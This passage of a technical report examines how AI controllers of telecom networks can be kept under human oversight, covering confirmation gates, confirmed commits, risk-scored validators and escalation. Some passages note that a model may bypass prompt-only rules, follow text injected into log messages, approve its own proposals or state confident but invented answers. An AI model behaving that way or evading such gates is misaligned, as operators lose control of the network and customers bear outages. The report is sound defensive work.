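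A controller that decides every five minutes gets its third warning ten minutes after the first. During that time, it could act twice on a model that no longer fits the network. A cautious controller could stop making changes at the first warning and call an operator only after the third. If the warnings stopped before then, it could resume without disturbing the operator.

### Drift detectors on wireless data

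Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues (2025), in *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications*, tested drift detectors that need no confirmed answers after deployment. One data set contained Bluetooth signal strengths used to locate a device. The other contained signal traces from wireless links, with and without faults. They created drift by adding locations or fault types that were absent from the training data.

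CFPT and TabAutoDrift are two proposed detectors. CFPT takes the new cases that the model scores at 90% or higher and treats the model's answers as correct. It then compares how well a second classifier learns the old and the new data. TabAutoDrift examines the data without using the model. Both detectors produce a score from 0 to 1 and recommend retraining when it is high enough.

| Detector | Location: drift detected | Location: false alarms | Links: drift detected | Links: false alarms |
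|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TabAutoDrift** | 9 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
| **CFPT** | 8 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| **DDM** (older method) | 7 of 10 | 3 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| **CUSUM** (older method) | 7 of 10 | 5 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
| **ADWIN** (older method) | 6 of 10 | 4 of 20 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 3 |

The new detectors look better, but the tests were small. Zero false alarms in 20 batches is consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%. Real drift may also be subtler than in the tests, where 10–55% of the cases in a batch came from new locations. CFPT has a further weakness for a fail-safe controller, because it starts from the model's own high scores, which may be wrong after a shift.

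Traffic forecasts are easier to monitor than diagnoses, because the actual traffic volume is known minutes later. *Multi-grained spatial-temporal feature complementarity for accurate online cellular traffic prediction* (2025) describes a monitor that learns the normal spread of forecast errors and reports drift when new errors no longer fit it.

*TUBO* (Yuan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) combines several forecasting models and uses the one with the lowest calibrated uncertainty. When it predicts a sudden burst of traffic, the network uses current measurements instead of a forecast. The paper reports up to 94% accuracy in predicting bursts, but bursts made up only about 1–2% of the data, so a program that never predicted one could be right about 98% of the time. Operators would therefore need to know how many bursts the software caught. Even the least uncertain model may be too uncertain to use,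 so a fail-safe version would also need to reject any model whose uncertainty exceeded a set limit.

### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a model answers a case only when its score reaches a threshold and refers the rest. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those. The idea goes back at least to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between errors and rejections. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites that work and a 2017 version of the idea for deep neural networks.

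Suppose a model makes 1,000 diagnoses and gets 60 wrong. A threshold keeps 700 of them, of which seven are wrong:

| | Cases | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All diagnoses** | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| **Answered** | 700 | 7 | 1% |
| **Referred for review** | 300 | 53 | About 18% |

Coverage is 70%, and the risk falls from 6% to 1%. Operators have to review 300 cases, including 247 that the model got right. The reduction in risk depends entirely on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. If both had the same spread of scores, the 700 answered cases would contain about 42 errors and the risk would still be 6%. The 1% is also an estimate, since seven errors in 700 cases are consistent with a true risk of up to about 2%.

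The threshold should depend on what an error costs. Let *w* be the cost of acting on a wrong diagnosis, *v* the cost of a review, and *p* the probability that the diagnosis is right. If a review always finds the error, acting without one is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × *w* < *v*, or *p* > 1 − *v*/*w*.

If a review takes 20 minutes of an engineer's time and a wrong action takes 400 minutes to repair, the confidence threshold for skipping review is 95%. This works only while the score is calibrated. If diagnoses scored at 95% are now right only 70% of the time, each unreviewed one leads to an average of 120 minutes of repair work, six times as long as a review. Under the strict form, the threshold only determines which cases become proposals and which go to a person as open questions.

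### Conformal prediction and the assumption that drift breaks

Conformal prediction produces a list of possible answers with a guarantee about how often the list contains the right one. To obtain lists that contain the true cause of a fault at least 95% of the time, engineers can proceed as follows:

1. They take 99 past faults with confirmed causes that the model did not train on. For each, they subtract the probability the model gave to the confirmed cause from 1. A high result means that the model considered the true cause unlikely.
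2. They sort the results and take the 95th smallest. Suppose it is 0.80. For *n* past cases and an allowed miss rate of α, the position is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new fault, they list every cause whose result would be 0.80 or less, which means every cause with a probability of at least 20%.

If the model gives 55% to a cut on link A–B, 30% to a faulty port on router A and 15% to an outdated counter, the list contains the cut and the faulty port. The controller could propose a repair when the list has exactly one cause and escalate when it has several or none.

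The guarantee assumes that the 99 old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely. The new result is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. This holds even for a poor model, although its lists tend to be long.

Drift breaks the assumption. After a software update, the model may give low probabilities to the true causes of many new faults. If 30% of the new results exceed 0.80, the lists omit the true cause 30% of the time, although they are supposed to include it 95% of the time. Engineers would have to detect the drift separately and repeat the procedure with recent cases.

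Even without drift, the 95% is an average over all lists, so short lists can miss the true cause more often. Suppose 700 of 1,000 lists contain only one cause, and 50 lists miss the true cause. If all 50 misses fall among those 700, the controller's proposals are wrong about 7% of the time.

### How reliable is a language model's stated confidence?

A confidence score is easy to obtain from a language model because the model can state one. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model answered 200 multiple-choice questions three times and gave the probability that its answer was right. The questions covered spatial reasoning, mathematics, exact words from books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day.

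A program that guessed among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, each scoring 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was among the newer models.

However, the Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. A model that was right 70% of the time and always gave 70% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score would be 0.21, also worse than the guessing program's. The five poor results therefore show that the scores were of little use, but they don't always show why.

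More reasoning doesn't consistently help. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, an earlier benchmark, AbstentionBench (2025), found that training models to reason could make them worse at declining questions they cannot answer.

Results on telecommunications questions are less encouraging. *Enhancing Confidence Estimation in Telco LLMs via Twin-Pass CoT-Ensembling* (Saenko, Gajjar and colleagues, 2026) tested three sizes of Google's open Gemma-3 model on multiple-choice questions about telecommunications standards and software. When the smallest model rated its confidence from 1 to 5 along with its answer, it gave nearly every answer a 4 or 5, whether right or wrong.

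The researchers then had each model review its own reasoning several times in separate runs and averaged the ratings. This lowered the calibration error of the two larger models on all three sets of questions. On the largest set, for example, it reduced the ECE of the 27-billion-parameter model from 0.255 to 0.172. They proposed that answers with an average of at least 4.5 could skip human review:

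| Model | Right overall | Right among answers rated at least 4.5 | Right among answers rated below 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-3 12B** | About 70% | 73% | 44% or less |
| **Gemma-3 27B** | About 74% | 78% | 60% or less |

More than a fifth of the top-rated answers were wrong, although Saenko and colleagues call that group a reliable basis for automatic acceptance. The group was only three or four percentage points more accurate than the models' answers as a whole. Low ratings were more informative and could help a controller decide what to escalate, but a high rating would be a poor reason to act.

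A review can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In one example, a model invented a meaning for the abbreviation CSAT and scored its own answer 5. The repeated reviews lowered the score to 1.66, but on the mistaken grounds that no such term exists in mobile networks. CSAT stands for "carrier-sensing adaptive transmission", a way for mobile networks to share radio spectrum with Wi-Fi.

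These were exam questions, so they are only indirect evidence about faults on a live network. Bilal and colleagues find the same gap across network operations, where the evidence for language-model agents is fairly strong for retrieving information or diagnosing faults but much less complete for changing configurations.

### Stated confidence, repeated answers or an external check?

Engineers can also ask a model the same question several times and count how often it gives its most common answer. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines this self-consistency score as *f*\*/*n*, where *f*\* is the count of the most common answer and *n* is the number of attempts. If eight of ten answers give link A–B as the cause, the score is 0.8. But all ten attempts use the same telemetry, so an outdated counter could produce the same wrong answer every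 time and a score of 1.

Stated confidence is usually the weakest of the three. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) found that it is systematically too high. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) concludes from earlier work that it tends to work for powerful models and fail for weaker ones. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) reviews work suggesting that combining stated confidence with agreement across answers is promising.

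A model's internal values can be a better guide to whether its answer is right than the confidence it states. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. On the same questions, simple classifiers that read the model's internal values ranked a right answer above a wrong one in roughly 60–80% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Carriers that rent a commercial model usually can't access those values.

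An external check is useful because it does not rely on the model's assessment of its own work. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) judges a proposed repair by how far it restores the network's intended behaviour. A carrier can use a verifier to check this before any change takes effect, regardless of the model's own score. Written diagnoses are harder to check. In the benchmark, three other language models grade them against a list of the actual faults, but nobody has such a list for a live network.

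None of these studies compares all three methods on the same network faults, so any ranking relies on results from separate studies. For configuration changes, an external check is the best choice if its data are correct. For diagnoses that no tool can check, agreement across repeated answers is probably a better sign of reliability than the model's stated confidence, but a carrier should first test this method on its own past faults.

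## How is a change held until an operator confirms it?

A confirmation gate, a program separate from the controller, holds a change until an operator approves it. The controller describes the change in full, but only the gate has the credentials to log in to the routers and alter their settings.

### Why an instruction is not a gate

An engineer could instead add an instruction to the model's prompt, the text that sets its task, to get approval before changing anything. The instruction makes an unapproved change less likely but doesn't prevent one. A model with write access to router A can misinterpret the instruction or stop following it during a long task, and the router will still carry out the model's commands. Smith and Pai also warn of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a log message or interface description that the model later reads. If the model has no write credentials,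 the router refuses the change in all these cases.

Bilal and colleagues want the separation between reasoning and action to be enforceable and auditable, rather than stated only in prompts. Smith and Pai recommend including the rules in the prompt as well, because the model will then make fewer proposals that the checks reject, but separate software still has to check every proposal.

GÉANT's *AI agents in network orchestration* (2026) describes a small trial in which AI agents managed a VLAN, a virtual network that shares physical equipment with others. A single agent making several dependent lookups could lose track of earlier results or choose an unsuitable next step. Smaller agents with one task each worked better. Careful prompts and a fixed output format reduced errors, but ordinary code gave the strongest protection by checking the model's output, handling the approval and verifying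 the result. The article contains no error rates, and the trial covered only one task.

Withholding credentials works only if the controller has no way around the gate. It must not have a second account with write access, approve its own proposals or edit the gate's rules. Smith and Pai do not let their agent change its own configuration, action lists or safety settings, even if the model's output includes such a change. The controller can keep read access for diagnosis.

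### One change, step by step

Suppose test packets have shown that link A–B in the four-router network is up but damages some of the packets that cross it. The controller wants to move 40 of the 60 Gb/s to the path through C, which would leave 20 Gb/s on the path through B and put 90 on the path through C. A gate that combines Smith and Pai's checks with operator approval would handle the change as follows:

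1. **Proposal.** The controller sends a structured record with the type of action, the router, the amount of traffic and the evidence. If the gate can't parse the record, it refers the case to a human.
2. **Permitted action types.** The gate looks for "move traffic" in two lists. Developers write a registry of everything the software can do, and the operator selects the actions to allow on this network. The action must be in both, and the model cannot add new types.
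3. **Parameter checks.** The gate checks that the amount is no more than 40 Gb/s and that the path through C would stay below 95% of its capacity. It rejects values outside the limits, however confident the model is.
4. **Prior state.** The gate reads the current traffic split from router A and stores it. If it can't, the change goes no further.
5. **Approval.** The operator reviews the proposal, the evidence and the stored state, then approves or rejects the change.
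6. **Execution.** The gate logs in to router A and makes exactly the approved change.
7. **Fresh measurement.** The gate collects new readings, because old ones describe the network before the change. It also bypasses any timer that suppresses repeated alarms. By default, Smith and Pai's agent waits 300 seconds before raising the same alarm again, so without the bypass a persistent fault could look like a repaired one.
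8. **Acceptance or reversal.** If the readings show the expected result, the change stays. Otherwise, the gate restores the stored state.

The automatic checks run before approval so that operators don't spend time on proposals that would fail anyway. Smith and Pai limit each action to one resource and exclude repairs in which later steps depend on the outcome of earlier ones. Their agent could not, for example, carry out the three-stage exchange of two traffic streams described in the earlier rollback example. A human would have to plan and approve that sequence.

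In the seventh step, the gate needs evidence from the right part of the network. Even if router A replies that it has accepted the new configuration, the traffic may still not reach D. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) presents EvidenceNet, a prototype that separates configuration by AI agents from acceptance of the result. EvidenceNet rejects readings that look satisfactory but come from the wrong place or no longer describe the network.

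In the EvidenceNet experiments, two verifier agents using different language models judged the result, and both missed deliberate defects that explicit rules caught. For the traffic move, the gate could use a rule such as "the path through C carries 85–95 Gb/s, and D receives all 110". EvidenceNet repaired every fault in the tests in one round, but its changes were broader than necessary. Under the strict form, each such repair would be a new control action and need its own approval.

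### Candidate configurations in NETCONF

Engineers can build part of this gate with the Network Configuration Protocol (NETCONF), a standard way for software to read and change a device's configuration. *NETCONF Protocol* (Enns, 2011), also known as RFC 6241, describes an optional feature called the candidate configuration. Software can edit this draft without affecting the running configuration, which the device is using. A commit then replaces the running configuration with the candidate. If the device can't apply the whole candidate, it must leave the running configuration unchanged.

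Several programs can edit the same candidate configuration, so it can change after the operator reviews it. If the operator reviews a candidate at 10:00, another program edits it at 10:01, and the gate commits it at 10:02, the router loads a configuration that nobody approved.

A program can lock the candidate to keep others from editing it. But while the controller holds the lock, the gate can't commit, and when the controller releases it, the router discards all uncommitted edits. The gate should therefore store the proposal outside the router and leave the candidate unchanged until the operator approves. It can then lock both configurations, write the approved version into the candidate and commit it. Engineers can also keep making changes while the operator decides, because the gate doesn't hold a lock during that time.

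RFC 6241 doesn't specify who may commit a configuration. The carrier has to set up its routers to refuse commits from the controller's account.

### How a confirmed commit pre-authorises its own reversal

A confirmed commit takes effect immediately, but the device reverses it unless a second commit, the confirming commit, arrives before a timer expires. An ordinary commit also takes effect immediately, but it stays in force until somebody changes the configuration again.

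| Event after a confirmed commit | What the device does |
|---|---|
| A confirming commit arrives within the limit, 600 seconds by default | Keeps the change |
| No confirming commit arrives | Restores the earlier configuration |
| The connection that made the change closes | Restores it at once, unless the commit was marked as persistent |
| The device restarts | Restores it |
| The operator or gate cancels the commit | Restores it at once |
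| Another confirmed commit arrives | Restarts the timer |

With a confirmed commit, the operator can approve moving 40 Gb/s to the path through C and, in the same step, approve restoring the old split if no confirmation arrives within ten minutes. This automatic rollback is consistent with the strict rule because the operator has authorised it in advance, with a stated condition and a known result, and neither the controller nor its model decides whether to carry it out.

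The router runs the timer itself, so it can still reverse the change if the change cuts the operator off. Juniper Networks' *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* describes how this works on its devices, where the rollback restores access when the deadline passes.

However, a confirmed commit applies the change before anybody confirms it, so it is not a confirmation gate. If the controller could issue one without approval and wrongly moved all 60 Gb/s to the path through C, the network could lose 10 Gb/s for ten minutes, or 750 gigabytes of customers' data. The operator therefore has to approve the change before the confirmed commit, and the timer is a second safeguard.

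The value of this safeguard depends on who sends the confirming commit. If the gate sends it automatically when the new readings pass, the timer protects against lost contact and failed checks, but not against harm that the readings don't show. If the operator sends it, they review the result as well as the proposal, but every change then needs two human decisions.

### When the reversal itself does harm

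An operator who approves a reversal in advance can't know exactly what the network will look like when the timer expires. Suppose 45 Gb/s of new traffic joins the path through B after the controller moves the 40 Gb/s away. That path now carries 65 Gb/s, and the reversal would raise this to 105 Gb/s. A shorter timer reduces this risk but leaves the operator less time to check the result.

The reversal can also remove changes that other people or programs made to the same router in the meantime. Enns strongly recommends locking shared configurations to prevent this.

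Hansford (2013), in *RFC Errata*, reported a problem with the standard's wording on a series of confirmed commits. Under a correction posted to the NETCONF mailing list, a device that receives no confirming commit returns to its state before the first commit in the series, not the last. An operator who approves the third change in a series therefore also approves a possible reversal of the first two. The IETF has held the correction for a future update of the standard.

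With several routers, the timers can expire in the wrong order. In the earlier example, engineers took link C–D out of use by updating router A first and then router C, because the opposite order would have made packets loop between them. Suppose the gate updates A at 10:00 and C at 10:01, both with the default ten-minute timer. If nobody confirms the changes, A returns to its old settings at 10:10 and C at 10:11. For one minute, A sends traffic bound for D to C, and C sends it back. Setting C's timer to eight minutes would avoid the loop, because C would then revert at 10:09, before A.

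### Smith and Pai's rules for autonomous agents

NETCONF provides a way to make and reverse changes but no rules about which ones need approval. Smith and Pai propose such rules in an individual IETF draft of March 2026, which has no official standing. The draft lists two expiry dates, 29 August and 25 September 2026, both of which have passed. There appears to be no later version.

The draft covers agents that can change a router without human approval of each action, so the strict form is outside its scope, though a strict gate can still use many of its checks. *LLM4Net (2026)*, another draft submitted to the IETF, is closer to the strict form. It calls full automation impractical because of model hallucination, operational errors and a lack of accountability, and proposes human-in-the-loop collaboration instead.

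In Smith and Pai's design, the AI model is strictly advisory. Every action in the registry has a risk level, and the operator sets the highest level at which the agent may act without confirmation. Actions above that level wait for human approval.

| Risk level | Examples | Under the default ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Clearing a counter, requesting fresh routes from a neighbour | No confirmation |
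| **Medium** | Resetting a connection between routers, switching an interface on or off | No confirmation |
| **High** | Changing a routing metric or a neighbour's configuration | Human approval |

Under the default ceiling, the agent could switch off router A's interface to B and interrupt 60 Gb/s without asking anyone. Even a low ceiling allows clearing a counter, which doesn't affect traffic but can erase a reading that a controller comparing telemetry needs to resolve a contradiction.

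Smith and Pai also limit how often the agent may act, by default to five actions an hour in total and three a day on any one target. The agent counts past actions from its stored records, so restarting it does not reset the limits.

A newly installed agent can't change anything. Its repair function is off, and its dry-run mode, which lets operators try the agent without live changes, is on. An operator has to change both settings to allow live changes, so they are harder to enable by accident.

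The agent also tracks its own health on a scale of five degradation levels. It may make changes only at level 0:

| Level | What has failed | What the agent may still do |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Nothing | Everything within its limits |
| **1** | Access to the AI model | Monitor, detect faults and send alerts |
| **2** | Notifications to humans | Monitor, detect faults and keep records |
| **3** | Permanent storage for its records | Keep local logs only |
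| **4** | Telemetry collection | Shut down safely |

This rule may conflict with the requirement that the agent automatically undo a repair that doesn't help. If notifications fail just after the repair, the agent drops to level 2, where it is not allowed to act autonomously, and the draft contains no exception for rollbacks. A confirmed commit would avoid the problem, because the router itself would undo the repair.

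### Checks that block when they fail

A gate also needs a default for when one of its own checks stops working. Smith and Pai recommend blocking the action. If the agent can't look up how many changes it has made, it should assume it has reached the limit. If it can't determine whether an interface is protected, it should treat the interface as protected. They express the general rule as a "SHOULD", which in IETF documents, unlike "MUST", allows exceptions for good reasons.

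These rules give the agent no way to recognise contradictory telemetry. Level 4 applies only when the agent can't collect telemetry at all. An agent that receives the contradictory readings for link A–B has collected its telemetry successfully, so it stays at level 0.

Smith and Pai's rule against acting under uncertainty does not include a threshold or a way to measure uncertainty. They recommend instructing the model to suggest human intervention when it is uncertain, which relies on the model detecting its own uncertainty. A carrier would need to add separate tests for telemetry conflicts and model reliability, and treat a failed test as it would a degraded component.

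### Guard Rail Validation: a risk score for each change

*Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (2026), by Sharma of the equipment maker Ericsson, proposes a gate that adjusts its checks to the risk of each change. The gate intercepts an AI agent's decision before it reaches the network, scores it on six dimensions and adds the weighted scores.

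In Sharma's main example, an agent tries to save energy by switching off a mobile cell that carries no traffic. The agent doesn't take into account that the cell is the only one in the area that serves emergency users.

| Dimension | Range of scores | Weight | Weighted score in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | 1 (one device) to 4 (whole network) | 1 | 1 |
| **Type of action** | 0 (read) to 4 (shut down) | 1 | 3 |
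| **Importance of the service** | 1 (connected machines) to 4 (emergency) | 1.5 | 6 |
| **Agent's autonomy** | 0 (advisory) to 2 (autonomous) | 1 | 2 |
| **Difficulty of reversal** | 0 (immediate) to 2 (irreversible) | 1 | 1 |
| **Recent pattern** | 0 (normal) to 2 (contradictory or unusually many decisions) | 1.5 | 0 |
| **Total** | Up to 21 after weighting | | **13** |

The total score determines how a change is checked. Changes that score up to 4 are executed immediately and logged, and those that score from 5 to 8 are compared with preset limits. From 9 to 12, one validator, which can be another model or a set of rules, must approve the change. From 13, the gate uses three validators by default and requires two to approve, or all three if the change affects an emergency service. In the example, one validator approves the change because the cell is empty, but the other two reject it, so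 the gate blocks the change and notifies the operator.

The cell's total barely places it in the top category. If the gate had treated the shutdown as immediately reversible, the total would have been 12 and only one validator would have decided. If that validator had been the one that agreed, the cell would have shut down. Sharma acknowledges that small changes in the weights can move decisions between categories and recommends first running the system in a logging-only mode.

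Guard Rail Validation mainly reduces the need for operator confirmation. If an autonomous controller moved 40 Gb/s between paths in the four-router network, the move would score 7: one point for scope, one for changing a setting, three for ordinary broadband and two for autonomy. Software would check the move against preset limits, and no operator would see it beforehand.

Sharma's design lets a change pass if nobody has set a limit for the value in question, whereas Smith and Pai would block an action when a check can't run. Sharma is also inconsistent about missing validators. One passage requires the gate to escalate high-risk changes if no validators are available, while others let it fall back to a weaker check.

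Sharma evaluates the design by matching its features to known threats and to requirements of the EU's AI Act, and reports no experiments. The paper therefore provides no evidence of how many harmful changes the gate would stop or how many useful ones it would block.

Some of the ideas would still be useful in a strict gate. Sharma's gate determines the type of action from the network's own data model, so an agent can't disguise a change as a read request. It also detects when decisions repeatedly reverse one another. A strict gate could use this to warn an operator that a proposal would undo a change made an hour earlier.

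### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Using several validators helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three validators misses a harmful change 10% of the time. The chance that at least two approve it is 2.8% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if all three make the same errors. The two EvidenceNet verifiers used different models and both missed the defects, so using another model does not guarantee independent errors.

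Ong, Côté and colleagues (2024) raised the same problem in an earlier patent, *Systems and Methods for Safeguarding Artificial Intelligence-Based Network Control*. They note that several AI systems that check one another can still agree on a harmful action, and that a successful small-scale test may not predict how a system behaves in a larger network or after it has learned from new data. The equipment maker Ciena owns the patent, which dates back to US applications from 2019.

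The patent describes control loops with one or more separate safeguard modules. It contrasts an "aggressive" algorithm, based on AI inference, with a "conservative" one, based on fixed expert rules. This resembles the Simplex architecture. A patent grant does not require evidence that the invention makes live networks safer, so it provides little evidence of how well such a safeguard would work.

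### When an approval goes stale

A gate can carry out the change that the operator approved and still cause harm if the network has changed since the approval. Suppose that at 10:00 the operator approves moving 40 Gb/s to the path through C, which is carrying 50 Gb/s. By 10:06, other traffic has raised that load to 65 Gb/s. If the gate then carries out the move, the load rises to 105 Gb/s, which exceeds the path's capacity.

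The simplest protection is to make approvals expire, but a change can become unsafe before its approval expires. Locking router A's configuration doesn't prevent this either, because demand can still grow or a link can still fail.

Belter and Głąbowski's proposal for rechecking decisions, which they call dependency-aware assurance, represents a decision *d* as

*d* = (*a*, α, δ),

where *a* is the action, α is the set of assumptions that must be true, and δ is the set of dependencies, such as shared links and other controllers. The decision is valid at time *t* only if the network state at *t* satisfies α and the dependencies are still within acceptable limits. A decision that was valid at 10:00 can therefore be invalid at 10:06, even though the model made no mistake.

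For the traffic move, α would include the condition that the path through C carries less than 55 Gb/s, so that adding 40 Gb/s keeps it below the 95% limit. δ would include that path and every controller that can put traffic on it. The gate would check both immediately before execution. At 10:06, the load would be 65 Gb/s, so the gate would withhold the change.

A neural network can't simply list all the assumptions behind its decisions. Belter and Głąbowski suggest assembling them from four sources:

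- Operators can set fixed conditions, such as a limit on link load.
- Software can record the network state in which the model made the decision.
- Explanation methods can estimate which measurements influenced the model most.
- Past results can show under which conditions similar decisions worked.

If the list may be incomplete, they suggest initially treating a decision as valid only while the relevant conditions stay the same. Taken literally, this would void the approval if the load on the path through C rose from 50 to 51 Gb/s, although the move would still be safe. The operator would have to approve the move again whenever traffic fluctuated. Setting a load limit of 55 Gb/s for the approval would avoid this, but somebody has to know that load is the condition that matters.

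When a decision is no longer valid, Belter and Głąbowski's system could modify, delay or reject it, or roll it back if it had already taken effect. In one example, the system reduces a radio carrier's power instead of switching it off, because another controller predicts more traffic. Under the strict form, the gate could delay or reject a change by itself, since neither alters the network state. A modified change would need a new approval, so if the operator had approved a move of 40 Gb/s, the gate could not move 25 Gb/s instead, even if 25 would fit. A rollback would need approval in advance, as with a confirmed commit.

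The proposal is still an initial model, and Belter and Głąbowski have not measured how long the checks would take. Some control loops in mobile networks run every 10 milliseconds to one second, which leaves little time to check dependencies and none to ask an operator. Changes at that speed are possible only as pre-authorised actions.

The final check also depends on telemetry. A load reading from four minutes earlier can't show that the path through C has room now, and some time always passes between the reading and the change. If the counters on that path contradict each other, the gate can't determine whether the load is below 55 Gb/s, so it should void the approval and return the proposal to the operator with the conflicting readings.

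## How does uncertainty reach a human reviewer?

When a controller is uncertain, it opens a case for an operator. It sends the conflicting evidence, reports that the network is on hold, and recommends no change. The case must reach someone who has time to review it and can still log in to the routers, which is hardest to ensure during an outage.

### Two meanings of escalation

Engineers use the word "escalation" for two different responses to a problem. In escalation to a human, the controller stops and passes the unresolved case to a person. In automated escalation, the controller takes a stronger or wider action by itself because a milder one failed or the situation is unclear. For example, if resetting the connection between routers A and B doesn't help, a controller might switch off the interface, and then move all traffic away from B.

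Smith and Pai allow a limited form of automated escalation. The mildest response is an alert, followed by clearing a counter and resetting a connection, and the strongest are switching an interface off and changing a routing metric. The agent should consider or try milder responses first, and it must call a human after a default of three retries. This limit is useful because a repair often fails when the diagnosis is wrong, and a stronger repair based on the same diagnosis can do more damage.

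### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 20 October 2025, automated escalation took working capacity out of service at Amazon's cloud-computing business, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. A separate software fault had already disrupted the region overnight. During the recovery, the system that checks the health of AWS's load balancers, which spread connections over many servers, brought new servers into use before their network settings had arrived. The problem then grew in four steps:

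1. Some health checks failed even though the equipment they tested was healthy. The results alternated between failing and passing, so automation kept removing equipment from service and putting it back.
2. These changes increased the load on the health-check system, which slowed down.
3. The delayed checks triggered a wider response, automatic failover, which took capacity out of service in whole groups of data centres.
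4. Where the remaining capacity was too small, customers' connections failed.

AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. Engineers disabled automatic failover at 9:36 a.m., after which all the healthy equipment returned to service and the connection errors stopped. The failover had reduced capacity in response to unreliable measurements, although it did not start the wider outage.

Rapidly alternating health check results suggest that the check may be at fault rather than the equipment. A controller with a fail-safe default would have left the equipment in service, including any that had really failed, and alerted an engineer. As a compromise, AWS decided to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover.

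### What an uncertain controller sends

Under the strict form, the operator hears from the controller whether it is confident or not. Uncertainty changes what the controller sends:

| | Confident controller | Uncertain controller |
|---|---|---|
| **Message** | A proposal and the evidence for it | The conflicting evidence, without a proposal |
| **Recommendation** | Make this change | Change nothing |
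| **Operator's decision** | Approve or reject | Decide which measurement is wrong, or what to test next |
| **Effect of a quick "yes"** | The network changes | The operator takes on the case |
| **Effect of no answer** | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |

If the controller lists moving the 60 Gb/s only as an option, the operator has to request a proposal for the move, and the gate can check that proposal in the usual way. Sending a proposal marked as low-confidence would instead let the operator approve the move with one click, without resolving the contradiction.

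Wu recommends involving people at the end of a stage of work, so that they receive a complete plan, a complete risk assessment and a specific decision to make. A controller with contradictory telemetry can't supply a complete plan, but it can still send the reviewer a specific question, such as whether traffic from A is arriving at B.

### When Smith and Pai's agent must call a human

Besides the general rule to escalate when uncertain, Smith and Pai list seven conditions under which the agent must escalate to a human:

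- The AI model recommends human intervention.
- The agent has used up its retries without solving the problem.
- It has reached its hourly limit on actions, and anomalies remain.
- A proposed action exceeds the risk level at which it may act alone.
- Several critical routing anomalies appear together.
- An automatic rollback takes place.
- Part of the agent has failed.

Under the strict form, the fourth condition applies to every proposal, so it can't distinguish a routine change from a case the controller can't interpret. A strict gate has to label the two differently.

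The last condition is impossible to meet if the part that sends notifications fails. To solve this, the agent can send a short message every minute to a separate monitoring system, which alerts an operator when the messages stop.

Smith and Pai restrict the agent to monitoring if it can't reach a human through any configured channel, such as email or a ticketing system. They argue that people can't step in when a repair does harm unless they learn its outcome. But a working channel doesn't guarantee that a person is reading the messages, since an email server can accept a notice at 3 a.m. while everyone is asleep.

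A channel can also fail in a way its designers did not plan for. During the 2025 outage, AWS customers couldn't open support cases for almost three hours, although the support system had moved to another region as planned. An account-checking system was returning invalid answers that blocked legitimate users. The support system could bypass this check if a request to it failed, but not if it returned an invalid answer. Carriers should therefore test whether a notice reaches a person and gets a reply, not only whether the server accepts it.

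After an escalation, Smith and Pai's agent cannot retry the same repair unless a human re-enables it or the anomaly clears and returns in a complete new detection cycle. The second exception is risky when measurements alternate, as they did at AWS, because each return could count as a new problem. The default limit of three actions a day on one target would eventually stop the agent. A strict controller should add the new readings to the existing case instead of treating them as a new problem.

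### A notice about link A–B

Smith and Pai require each notice to describe the problem, the device's state, any actions taken and their outcomes, the AI model's analysis and recommendations, the next steps for the operator, and the urgency. For the contradiction about link A–B, the controller could send this notice at 02:13:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| **Problem** | Telemetry conflict on link A–B. Router A reported the link down at 02:10, but A's counter showed 60 Gb/s leaving for B at 02:11. |
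| **Urgency** | High. If the link is down, the network is losing 60 Gb/s. |
| **Network state** | On hold since 02:11. The counters show 60 Gb/s on the path through B and 50 Gb/s on the path through C. |
| **Actions taken** | No control actions. New readings at 02:12 gave the same result. Ten test packets from A did not reach B, but a filter at B may have discarded them. |
| **Analysis** | A's status report may be false, or its counter may be stuck at an old value. The evidence does not settle which. |
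| **Recommendation** | Change nothing yet. |
| **Next steps** | Check B's counter for received traffic, due at 02:15. Send test packets from B to A. |
| **Risk of acting now** | Moving all 60 Gb/s would put 110 Gb/s on the path through C, which can carry 100. |
| **Deadline** | 02:18. The case then goes to the second engineer on duty, and the hold continues. |

The last two rows go beyond the draft's requirements. The time of each reading also matters, because one of the two explanations is an out-of-date counter.

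### What happens when nobody answers

Smith and Pai's approval rule requires the agent to wait for a human but sets no deadline, so a carrier needs its own rules for unanswered requests.

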